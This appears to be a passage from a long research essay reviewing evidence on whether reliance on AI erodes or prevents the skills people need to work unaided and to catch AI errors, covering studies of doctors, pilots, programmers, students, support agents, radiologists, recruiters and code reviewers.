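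The 2023 paper explains the loss as a vicious circle. As the accountants relied more on the software, both they and the firm became complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, checked its output less carefully and did less to maintain their own competence. Their skills eroded, which made them more dependent on the software. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Workers and managers may not notice the loss while the software works, and in this firm it became apparent only when the software was gone.

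The case illustrates well how fallback skill can disappear, but it is weak evidence of how much skill people lose. The researchers did not test anyone before or after the change. They relied on 18 interviews, and in the first round at the company only three interviewees mentioned the program, two of whom worked directly on fixed assets. The staff were also learning a new system at the time, which would have caused difficulties even if they had forgotten nothing. Over ten years, some of the people doing the job may never have learned to do it by hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues include such undeveloped knowledge in their definition of "skill erosion", so the term covers both deskilling and never-skilling.

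Office automation does not always reduce workers' skill. The 2018 paper cites one study of business management software that found no deskilling, and another that found workers lost some knowledge of the task but gained knowledge of the system. This may work well for an employer until it changes systems, as the Finnish firm did.

### Flying by hand and thinking ahead

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues also cite aviation, where they say excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. But pilots need at least two kinds of skill when the autopilot is off, which don't seem to fade in the same way. They have to control the aircraft by hand, and they have to know where it is, what should happen next and whether the instruments are accurate.

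In *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots*, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots who had recently done more hand flying tended to fly better by hand in a simulator. This is a correlation across pilots, so it does not show how quickly any one pilot got worse.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the manual and cognitive skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument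 had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

The result only partly fits Bainbridge's argument, because she expected manual skill to deteriorate as well as knowledge, and these pilots' manual skill mostly had not. But the weaknesses they did show are worrying for oversight, because an overseer's work is more like noticing a failed instrument than landing by hand. As with the accountants, the researchers had no record of how well the pilots had performed before coming to rely on automation.

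### What workers fear

Many health workers worry that AI will erode their skills. Scientific American reports a June 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey appears to be by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells clinical decision tools. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* says that 74% of clinicians expect deskilling to be one of the greatest risks of relying on AI too much. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* cites another survey, in which 88% of doctors were at least mildly apprehensive about skill loss.

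These surveys measure worry and did not test anyone's skill. The wording also makes a large difference. A doctor who is "mildly apprehensive" may not think the problem is serious, and one who calls deskilling a great risk may be thinking of colleagues or trainees. People who have used a specific tool sometimes report less worry. In a survey of 124 endoscopists at US veterans' hospitals who had worked with AI polyp detection, only a quarter worried about over-reliance, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* in GI & Hepatology News.

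A lack of worry wouldn't be reassuring either, since the Finnish accountants lost skills without anyone noticing. The surveys are more useful as a sign of how many people the question now affects. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly three-quarters of the doctors in the Wolters Kluwer survey used AI for work at least once a week, up from 38% a year earlier.

### How to isolate skill loss

A convincing study would need a comparison group that did not get the AI, which the Polish study lacked. The US veterans' health system has shown that this is feasible on a large scale. It gave AI polyp detectors to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the rest. Both groups were followed over the same months, so a national change in patients or workload would have shown up in both.

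But the veterans' study measured how well doctors did when AI was available. To detect skill loss, researchers would have to switch the AI off on some days and compare the doctors' unaided results with those of doctors who had never had it. Jason Dominitz, the study's first author, considers it an open question whether the devices make experienced endoscopists worse at finding polyps on their own.

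Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without, in random order. This design compares doctors with themselves, but it works badly if the loss of skill is long-lasting, because a doctor who starts with AI would carry that loss into the period without it. Introducing AI at different clinics on different dates would avoid that problem.

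Neither design separates lost skill from inattention, so researchers would also need to give the doctors a standard test. The doctors could look for adenomas in recorded colonoscopies where the researchers already know the locations, and they would know they were being scored. If their test scores held steady while their unaided detection rate at work fell, that would suggest inattention, whereas a fall in both would suggest lost skill. Repeating the test at intervals after the AI was removed would show how much skill returned and how quickly.

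Until someone runs such a study, estimates of how fast people lose skill rest on a handful of cases that differ in many ways. The decline in Poland appeared within about three months, among doctors who were still practising, which suggests a change in attention that they might reverse quickly. In Norway, experienced doctors performed at about their old level after the clinics took the AI away, though they may never have lost any skill. The accountants' loss was discovered after software had done nearly all of the work for more than a decade, and they had to relearn the procedures. How much of the task people hand over may therefore matter more than how long they have used the AI, but no study has varied the two separately.

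## Can people who learn a job with AI do it without AI?

Researchers detect never-skilling by comparing people who learned a task with AI to people who learned it without. In two randomised experiments, one with programmers and one with school students, people who could get complete answers from a chatbot did worse once they had to work without it. But customer-support agents seem to have learned from their AI system, and still handled chats faster when it broke down. Much of the difference probably comes from which parts of the task the AI left to the learner.

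### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot that would write the full, correct code on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

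The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The point totals in the paper imply a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. AI helped people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

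The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find an error in code and work out its cause, and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, and the quiz had only 14 questions, so the result is tentative. But they have a plausible explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, while the typical AI user ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the quiz tested.

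The debugging result bears most directly on oversight, because an engineer who has to correct an AI agent or take over from it must notice that its code is wrong and understand why. However, nobody had to check an AI's work in the quiz. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that reading a lot of code teaches people to anticipate its failures. Both groups read code during the tasks, yet the AI group trailed the other group most at finding faults. But they read for only half an hour, far less than years of code review would involve.

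Some AI users learned as much as the people without AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
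| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Going by these averages, the 12 people who used the AI to understand the code scored about 69%, close to the group without AI, and the other 12 scored about 33%. The people who ran into errors and kept asking the AI to fix them were the slowest and scored the lowest. Retyping the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, which suggests that effort to understand code matters more than time spent on it.

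The groups are tiny, however, and participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have done well anyway. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that these habits caused the better scores.

The experiment is also better evidence about learning one tool than about learning a profession. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The researchers paid them a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, so the participants had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. The researchers quizzed them right after the tasks and did not test them again. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to impair learning more than their chatbot did, because an agent leaves the person even less to do, but they did not test one.

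### Students who lose their chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. It was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the set-up in detail. In each of four 90-minute sessions over one term, teachers reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised it, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

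The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Some also had an open chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that would answer whatever students asked. Others had a guided tutor built on the same model. Its hidden instructions included the correct solutions, common student mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer.

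Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot than with textbooks alone, and 127% higher with the tutor. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, students who had practised with the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only textbooks, averaging about 27 points out of 100 instead of about 32. This 17% is a relative difference, so it isn't comparable with the 17 percentage points in the programming experiment. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had used only textbooks.

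Unlike the open chatbot, the tutor gave correct information and withheld answers, and either difference could have prevented the harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the open chatbot as a "crutch". The message students sent it most often was "What is the answer?" The chatbot might instead have taught students wrong methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems. In that case, students should have done worst on exam problems that resembled the ones it got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, by far the most common kind, and only a weak one for errors of arithmetic. The cause matters because current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but a more accurate chatbot would still give away the answer.

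The students were poor judges of what they had learned. Those with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. The programmers were more realistic. Those with AI rated their learning lower than the others did, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. If many learners resemble the students, employers can't count on trainees to notice a missing skill and ask for more practice.

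The tutor had no measurable effect on exam scores, even though its users had scored more than twice as well during practice. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) found a more encouraging result in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*. In their experiment with 274 people, those who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT learned more than those who received no help, and about as much as those who received hints from human tutors. But it is easier to improve on no help than on a textbook and class notes. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can learn from AI help that doesn't solve the problem for them, but not that it teaches better than ordinary methods.

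### Support agents during AI outages

The best evidence that people can learn a job from AI comes from *Generative AI at Work*, a study of 5,172 customer-support agents by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. The agents' company introduced an AI system that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the system resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less experienced and lower-skilled agents improved the most. New agents who had AI from the start were as fast within two months as agents without it were after eight to ten months.

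The economists also looked at outages, when technical faults stopped the AI's suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. These are close to a direct test of how well agents work without AI. During outages, agents who had been using the AI handled chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got it. They were not much faster if the outage came one month after they started using AI, but they were clearly faster after three months, as one would expect if they were gradually learning from the suggestions.

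The estimates are imprecise because outages were rare. Customers may also have had different kinds of problems during outages. The economists could measure only how long each chat lasted, and a short chat may leave the problem unsolved. They did not report separate outage results for new and experienced agents, so it is unclear whether new agents kept their gains. Working faster without AI also does not show that an agent would recognise a bad suggestion.

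The programmers who relied most on the AI learned least, but the agents who had followed their AI's suggestions most closely stayed faster during outages. Agents who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no improvement.

### Why the results differ

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) compares the school experiment with the customer-support study and suggests that the results may differ because of what people have to do with the AI's advice. An agent who receives a suggested reply has to decide whether to send it or change it, then sees how the customer reacts and soon has another chance to use what worked. A student who copies a solution can skip all the reasoning the exercise was meant to teach.

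The content of the advice may also matter. The support system had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, so each suggestion was an example of the skill a new agent needed. Sending good replies is a large part of the agent's job, so even an agent who copies one gets useful practice, but pasting in working code gives a programmer very little practice at debugging. This would explain why following the AI closely was associated with more learning in the study of support agents and less in the study of programmers.

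Research on calculators fits this account. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two meta-analyses of classroom studies, by Hembree and Dessart (1986, 79 studies) and Ellington (2003, 54 studies). Both found that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. A student with a calculator still has to decide which calculation the problem needs, whereas a chatbot can make that decision as well as do the arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues give a similar reason why generative AI might not improve skills as calculators did, but they describe it as a hypothesis with limited support. They also don't distinguish between tests taken with and without calculators, and only tests without them measure unaided performance.

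The studies differ in other ways that could matter just as much. The support agents had months of daily practice, while the programmers had about half an hour. The agents also handled familiar kinds of request, and the economists measured their speed, whereas the quiz and the exam tested understanding. The school experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of design, since both chatbots used the same model, but the tutor both had correct solutions and refused to give answers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Tsipursky also says researchers have yet to test the explanation.

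### Are companies hiring fewer beginners?

People also fail to acquire a skill if nobody hires them to practise it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, analysed payroll records up to June 2026 from a group of US firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people. Since November 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in less exposed occupations. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

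Firms had mostly cut their hiring of young people and had not let many more of them go. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to support their own work. This resembles the pattern in the learning studies, because beginners tend to be losing opportunities in the jobs where AI would also leave them least to practise.

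The decline has been measured, but how much of it AI caused is uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. They caution that the gap shrinks when they account for occupations' education levels, that employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, and that the pattern is weaker in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

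Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) reports a similar result from a second study. Hosseini and Lichtinger examined data on 65 million workers at 280,000 firms and found that firms adopting generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring compared with other firms, while their senior employment barely changed. But firms that adopt AI may also differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring, a problem Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise about comparisons of this kind.

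Employers' statements about their plans are harder to interpret. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) reports that most firms intend to keep hiring at entry level, but they could do so while hiring fewer people than before. The News International's *AI is quietly wiping out entry-level jobs, experts warn* (2026) cites a survey of 1,500 British business leaders in which 51% said AI had affected their hiring practices, which could mean anything from cutting junior posts to screening applications with AI.

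### Trainees who review what AI produces

Those who do get hired may have different work to learn from. The News International describes a London advertising agency where one junior employee now handles five client accounts that once needed a small team. AI does the research, gathers the data and writes the first drafts. The junior probably learns more about dealing with clients than earlier juniors did, and may learn less about research and writing, but nobody has tested either.

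Junior programmers describe a similar trade-off. In the interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most participants said that learning through AI tends to be quicker but shallower than reading documentation and working through errors. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something, since AI answers those questions. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. This could make better use of senior colleagues' time, but it may also give them fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

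The survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) also suggests that engineers are learning fewer programming languages, or learning them less thoroughly, and concentrating on software design and directing AI agents. Whether that is a loss depends on whether they will later have to find faults in code in those languages.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees used AI tools for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, but 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. It also mentions a second-year resident (a doctor in specialist training) who struggled to explain the reasoning behind a "flawless" patient note written by AI, a problem that a supervisor could not have seen from the note alone.

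Tsim and colleagues distinguish never-skilling from "mis-skilling", in which a trainee acquires a flawed skill that looks like a real one. They cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than no explanation did, and the students' confidence no longer matched their accuracy. The experiment shows that bad explanations can mislead trainees while they are using them. Researchers would have to test the same students later, without the explanations, to learn whether they had picked up a lasting bad habit.

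Most of this evidence is trainees' own impressions, which are unreliable even when AI is not involved. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had examined and questioned simulated patients. Trainees could therefore be wrong whether they say that AI has made their learning shallower or feel that they are learning well.

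### Forecasts of a shortage of experts

Brookings predicts that these trends will lead to a shortage of expert judgement. It argues that AI is productive today largely because experienced people know what to ask it and when to doubt it, and that they learned this by doing routine work that AI now does. It expects that as they retire, their replacements in the 2040s will cope with familiar tasks but be much worse at new and ambiguous ones. If so, fewer people would also be able to oversee AI where oversight is hardest.

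This is a forecast, and some of its steps have stronger evidence than others. The fall in young people's employment is well documented in payroll data, though it may reverse and AI may not be the main cause. The claim that people who train with AI fail to develop judgement has much weaker support, because researchers have measured only lower scores on tests taken minutes after a short task. The customer-support study gives some evidence against it, although Brookings argues that such work mostly involves retrieving known answers and so is weak evidence about expertise.

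The forecast also depends on AI not becoming a good teacher. Brookings accepts that it could, but argues that the systems people use are built to supply answers. Its claim that no commercial product makes users struggle productively is too strong, because Shen and Tamkin point to learning modes in both ChatGPT and Claude Code. It is less clear how many trainees would choose such a mode with a deadline approaching. Employers could also have juniors do some work by hand, or AI could become good enough at difficult cases that fewer human experts would be needed.

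Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not predict what will happen next. People who started their careers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 have at most about four years of experience, so few of them have reached the senior roles that the forecast concerns.

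## How well do people catch an AI's mistakes, and does expertise help?

People who worry about lost and missing skill assume that skilled people catch more of an AI's mistakes than unskilled people do. Researchers can test this by mixing wrong advice in with right advice and seeing who follows the wrong advice. In one such experiment in 2023, when the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists reached the right answer more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

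### Radiologists given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

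Experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestion was right. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. With a good AI system, radiologists would all do about equally well on most cases, so a hospital would find it hard to tell from everyday results which of them could catch an error.

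Inexperienced radiologists were especially easy to mislead when the suggested rating was too high, a mistake that would tend to send healthy women for unnecessary tests. Their average bias score on these cases was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

The radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment has no baseline for unaided work. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway, in which case the wrong advice did less damage than the figures suggest. This matters less when comparing the groups, since they all rated the same images. But the groups were small, and the very experienced radiologists may have been more confident about disagreeing with a machine, as well as more skilled. The supposed AI was also wrong on 30% of the later cases. A more reliable system would make fewer errors,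 and radiologists would have less reason to look for them.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in a language model's answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

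Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked, or not at all. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could consult it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they never opened it. Access to right answers raised the share solved by about 25 percentage points, and access to wrong ones lowered it by about 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15).

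The chatbot also raised people's confidence, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who had it rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

In the first experiment, participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer as one's own without evaluating it. They regard it as broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning altogether.

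But the 80% figure probably overstates how much reasoning people gave up. The experiments recorded people's answers, not their thinking, and the chatbot's wrong answer was one that many people reach by themselves. Participants working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The 14-point loss probably understates the harm to those who took advice, because it includes the puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. When people opened it and its answer was wrong, they solved at most about 20% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. Part of that gap may arise because people consulted the chatbot on the puzzles they found hardest.

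In the first experiment, participants who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, and those who trusted AI more were more likely to. Test scores did not predict who followed wrong answers in the second experiment, but they did when Shaw and Nave combined all three experiments. The test measures general reasoning, which is different from knowing a job well.

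Language models can mislead professionals too. *What do we actually know about the impacts of AI*, a Substack essay, describes an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On a task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Professional experience did not prevent this harm, but the comparison doesn't show whether beginners would have done worse.

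### Time limits, bonuses and feedback

Shaw and Nave's second experiment suggests that being rushed is not the main reason people accept wrong advice. They gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). The limit did cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, and it lowered accuracy by similar amounts whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

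The time limit had more effect on what happened after someone rejected a wrong answer. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 6% of the time under the limit, about 12 percentage points less than without it. They more often rejected the answer and then gave another wrong one. An overseer in a hurry may similarly sense that something is wrong but not have time to work out what.

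The third experiment tested whether people would do better with an incentive. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| Condition | Accuracy without AI | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

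Participants with the bonus and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% for the others, so many people could evidently catch more errors than they normally did. But the feedback also showed participants that the chatbot was unreliable, and the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of trying harder. Even with the bonus and feedback, participants did about 19 points worse when the chatbot was wrong than without AI, although the figures without AI are based on only one puzzle per person.

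Employers could pay bonuses for catching errors, but would struggle to give reviewers prompt feedback. A radiologist or code reviewer may not learn for months, or ever, whether an approval was a mistake. If employers could find out immediately, they would have much less need for the review.

### Does a better AI make people less careful?

As AI improves, it gives wrong advice less often, but people may also stop checking for it. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), argues that a better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions. The paper starts with a simple economic model in which a recruiter can either follow the AI's signal about a candidate without effort, or make an effort and be certain of deciding correctly. The effort is worthwhile only if the AI's signal leaves enough doubt about the candidate.

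Suppose the recruiter considers the effort of examining an application to be a tenth as important as making a correct decision. If a mediocre AI leaves them 80% sure about a candidate, they examine the application and get it right. With a better AI that leaves them 94% sure, they skip the examination and get 6% of such candidates wrong. Skipping it is sensible, because the effort would outweigh the expected benefit. Accuracy therefore falls as the AI improves, then rises again once the AI makes so few errors that they hardly matter.

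The model assumes that effort always produces the right answer, a simplification that Dell'Acqua acknowledges. This assumption makes checking look more valuable than it would be for a recruiter who often misjudges candidates.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Recruiters received either no AI advice or AI advice whose quality Dell'Acqua chose at random and disclosed to them. The results below cover the last 32 applications, exclude recruiters who failed an attention check, and adjust for differences between the groups.

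| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the recruiters | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua's main claim is that recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI. The difference in accuracy alone is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The difference is borderline statistically significant only on a score that also counts how confident the recruiters were.

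The evidence on time is stronger. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% longer on each application than the other recruiters. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the better AI doesn't seem to have made them less careful than they would have been alone. The weaker AI seems to have made people work longer, perhaps because they disagreed with it more often and had to decide who was right. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, another measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the groups.

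Dell'Acqua also reports that experienced recruiters gained more from the weaker AI and less from the near-perfect one, and suggests this is because they were more willing to rely on their own judgement. If so, expertise would help people catch an AI's errors but be harmful when the AI is right. However, recruiters rated their own experience, and the differences between experienced and inexperienced recruiters are small compared with the margins of error.

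Recruiters also overrode the AI when it was right. Those with the near-perfect AI knew it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they overrode about 15% of its recommendations, and nearly all of those overrides were wrong. Telling overseers to be more sceptical may therefore lead to more bad overrides as well as more good ones.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters who used the 85% AI would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it. He doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two groups would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time. The instructions said the better AI performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the weaker one "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording instead of the accuracy figures, and a less flattering description of the better AI might have kept its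 users as alert as the other group.

Popular accounts often exaggerate the result. The Substack essay says that recruiters with the best AI did worse than those with a mediocre one, but the group with the near-perfect AI did best of all. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none, but in the paper they did slightly better. The study seems to have remained a working paper, since *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later article by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, lists it as one.

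### How developers review an agent's code

Many of the shortcuts developers take with coding agents replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, a developer who treats passing tests as proof of correct code asks whether the tests passed instead of whether they test the right things. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users of language models similarly took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. They also note that experts rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field, as with the developer who shipped a feature in Go.

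People may also find it harder to check AI's answers to problems they needed AI to solve. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. By the last survey, 74% used AI for difficult problems and 57% for simple ones, but participants were less confident that they could prove an answer correct when the problem was harder. This is weak evidence because each survey had only 21 to 36 participants and there was no comparison group.

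*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on reviewing AI-written code at work. It covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. By April 2026, active developers were each writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

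The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the amount of code. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Over the study period:

- the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%;
- the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%;
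- the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Reviewers were probably examining each change less closely. Good code may need no comment, but it is unlikely that none of the extra code needed any.

Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-authored ones were about as likely as others to receive a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to be merged after the first human review. This suggests that review declined mainly because of the amount of code. However, the company decided which pull requests to label as AI-authored, and these may have differed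 from the rest in other ways.

### Why few reversals do not prove good review

Developers can undo a faulty change with another pull request, called a revert. If weaker review had let through many more serious faults, reverts would probably have become more common, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it doesn't support a stronger claim.

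A revert requires someone to notice the fault. A subtle error may stay in place for months if nobody reads the code closely, and a lower revert rate could even mean that people are checking less. Reverts also miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, so He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same codebase than a new feature. But they could not tell whether a fix concerned the same files, and they did not count fixes by another developer.

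The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had risen about 1.4-fold, but pull requests had risen about 1.8-fold, so the share fell.

Most importantly, the number of reverts depends on how good the code is as well as how well people review it. If the AI writes better code than the developers did, or if AI reviewers catch more errors, reverts could stay flat while human reviewers become much worse at finding mistakes. To measure how well human reviewers find mistakes, the company would have to plant known faults in pull requests and count how many the reviewers found, much as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms.

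Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands came closer to this, though it tested the approval of single actions rather than code review. Fatigue may explain why refusals became rarer during a session, but it can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command near the start. Some may not have read it, while others may have read it without recognising the danger.

### Skill, attention, time or information?

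No experiment has varied skill, attention, time and information together, so the exact share of the failures that each one causes is unknown. The evidence suggests that lack of skill and lack of effort are both large causes, and that lack of time matters most where there is more AI output than people can check.

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the best estimate of how much skill helps people catch an AI's mistakes. Inexperienced radiologists were about 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong than when they were right. For very experienced radiologists, the drop was about 37 points, nearly two-fifths smaller. If deskilled experts came to perform like beginners, they would miss many more errors, but the experiment did not test people who had lost skill. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who learned with AI fell furthest behind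 on debugging, which also suggests that errors are harder to find without the relevant skill.

The remaining 37 points are harder to explain by lack of skill, since these radiologists rated most of the other images correctly. Some of the drop may reflect harder images, and some probably reflects a tendency to look less closely once a plausible answer is on the screen. In the puzzle experiment, bonuses and feedback led people to accept 58% of the AI's wrong answers, down from 80%. So people could reject at least a quarter of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. Many of the rest may have been too hard for them, because even with bonuses and feedback, people working alone got 36% of the puzzles wrong.

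Lack of time had little effect on whether people believed the chatbot, but it made them worse at finding the right answer themselves. Lack of time was probably also the main constraint at the company that He and colleagues studied, where reviewers' workloads doubled but the number of detailed reviews they wrote did not increase. The researchers did not measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

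Extra care can't make up for limited information. The recruiters had only brief details about each applicant, and were right about 75% of the time with either imperfect AI. Spending ten more seconds on an application may have helped them compensate for the weaker AI, but they still did only slightly better than recruiters with no AI, who were right 72% of the time.

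## Why might an employer let the skill needed for oversight decline?

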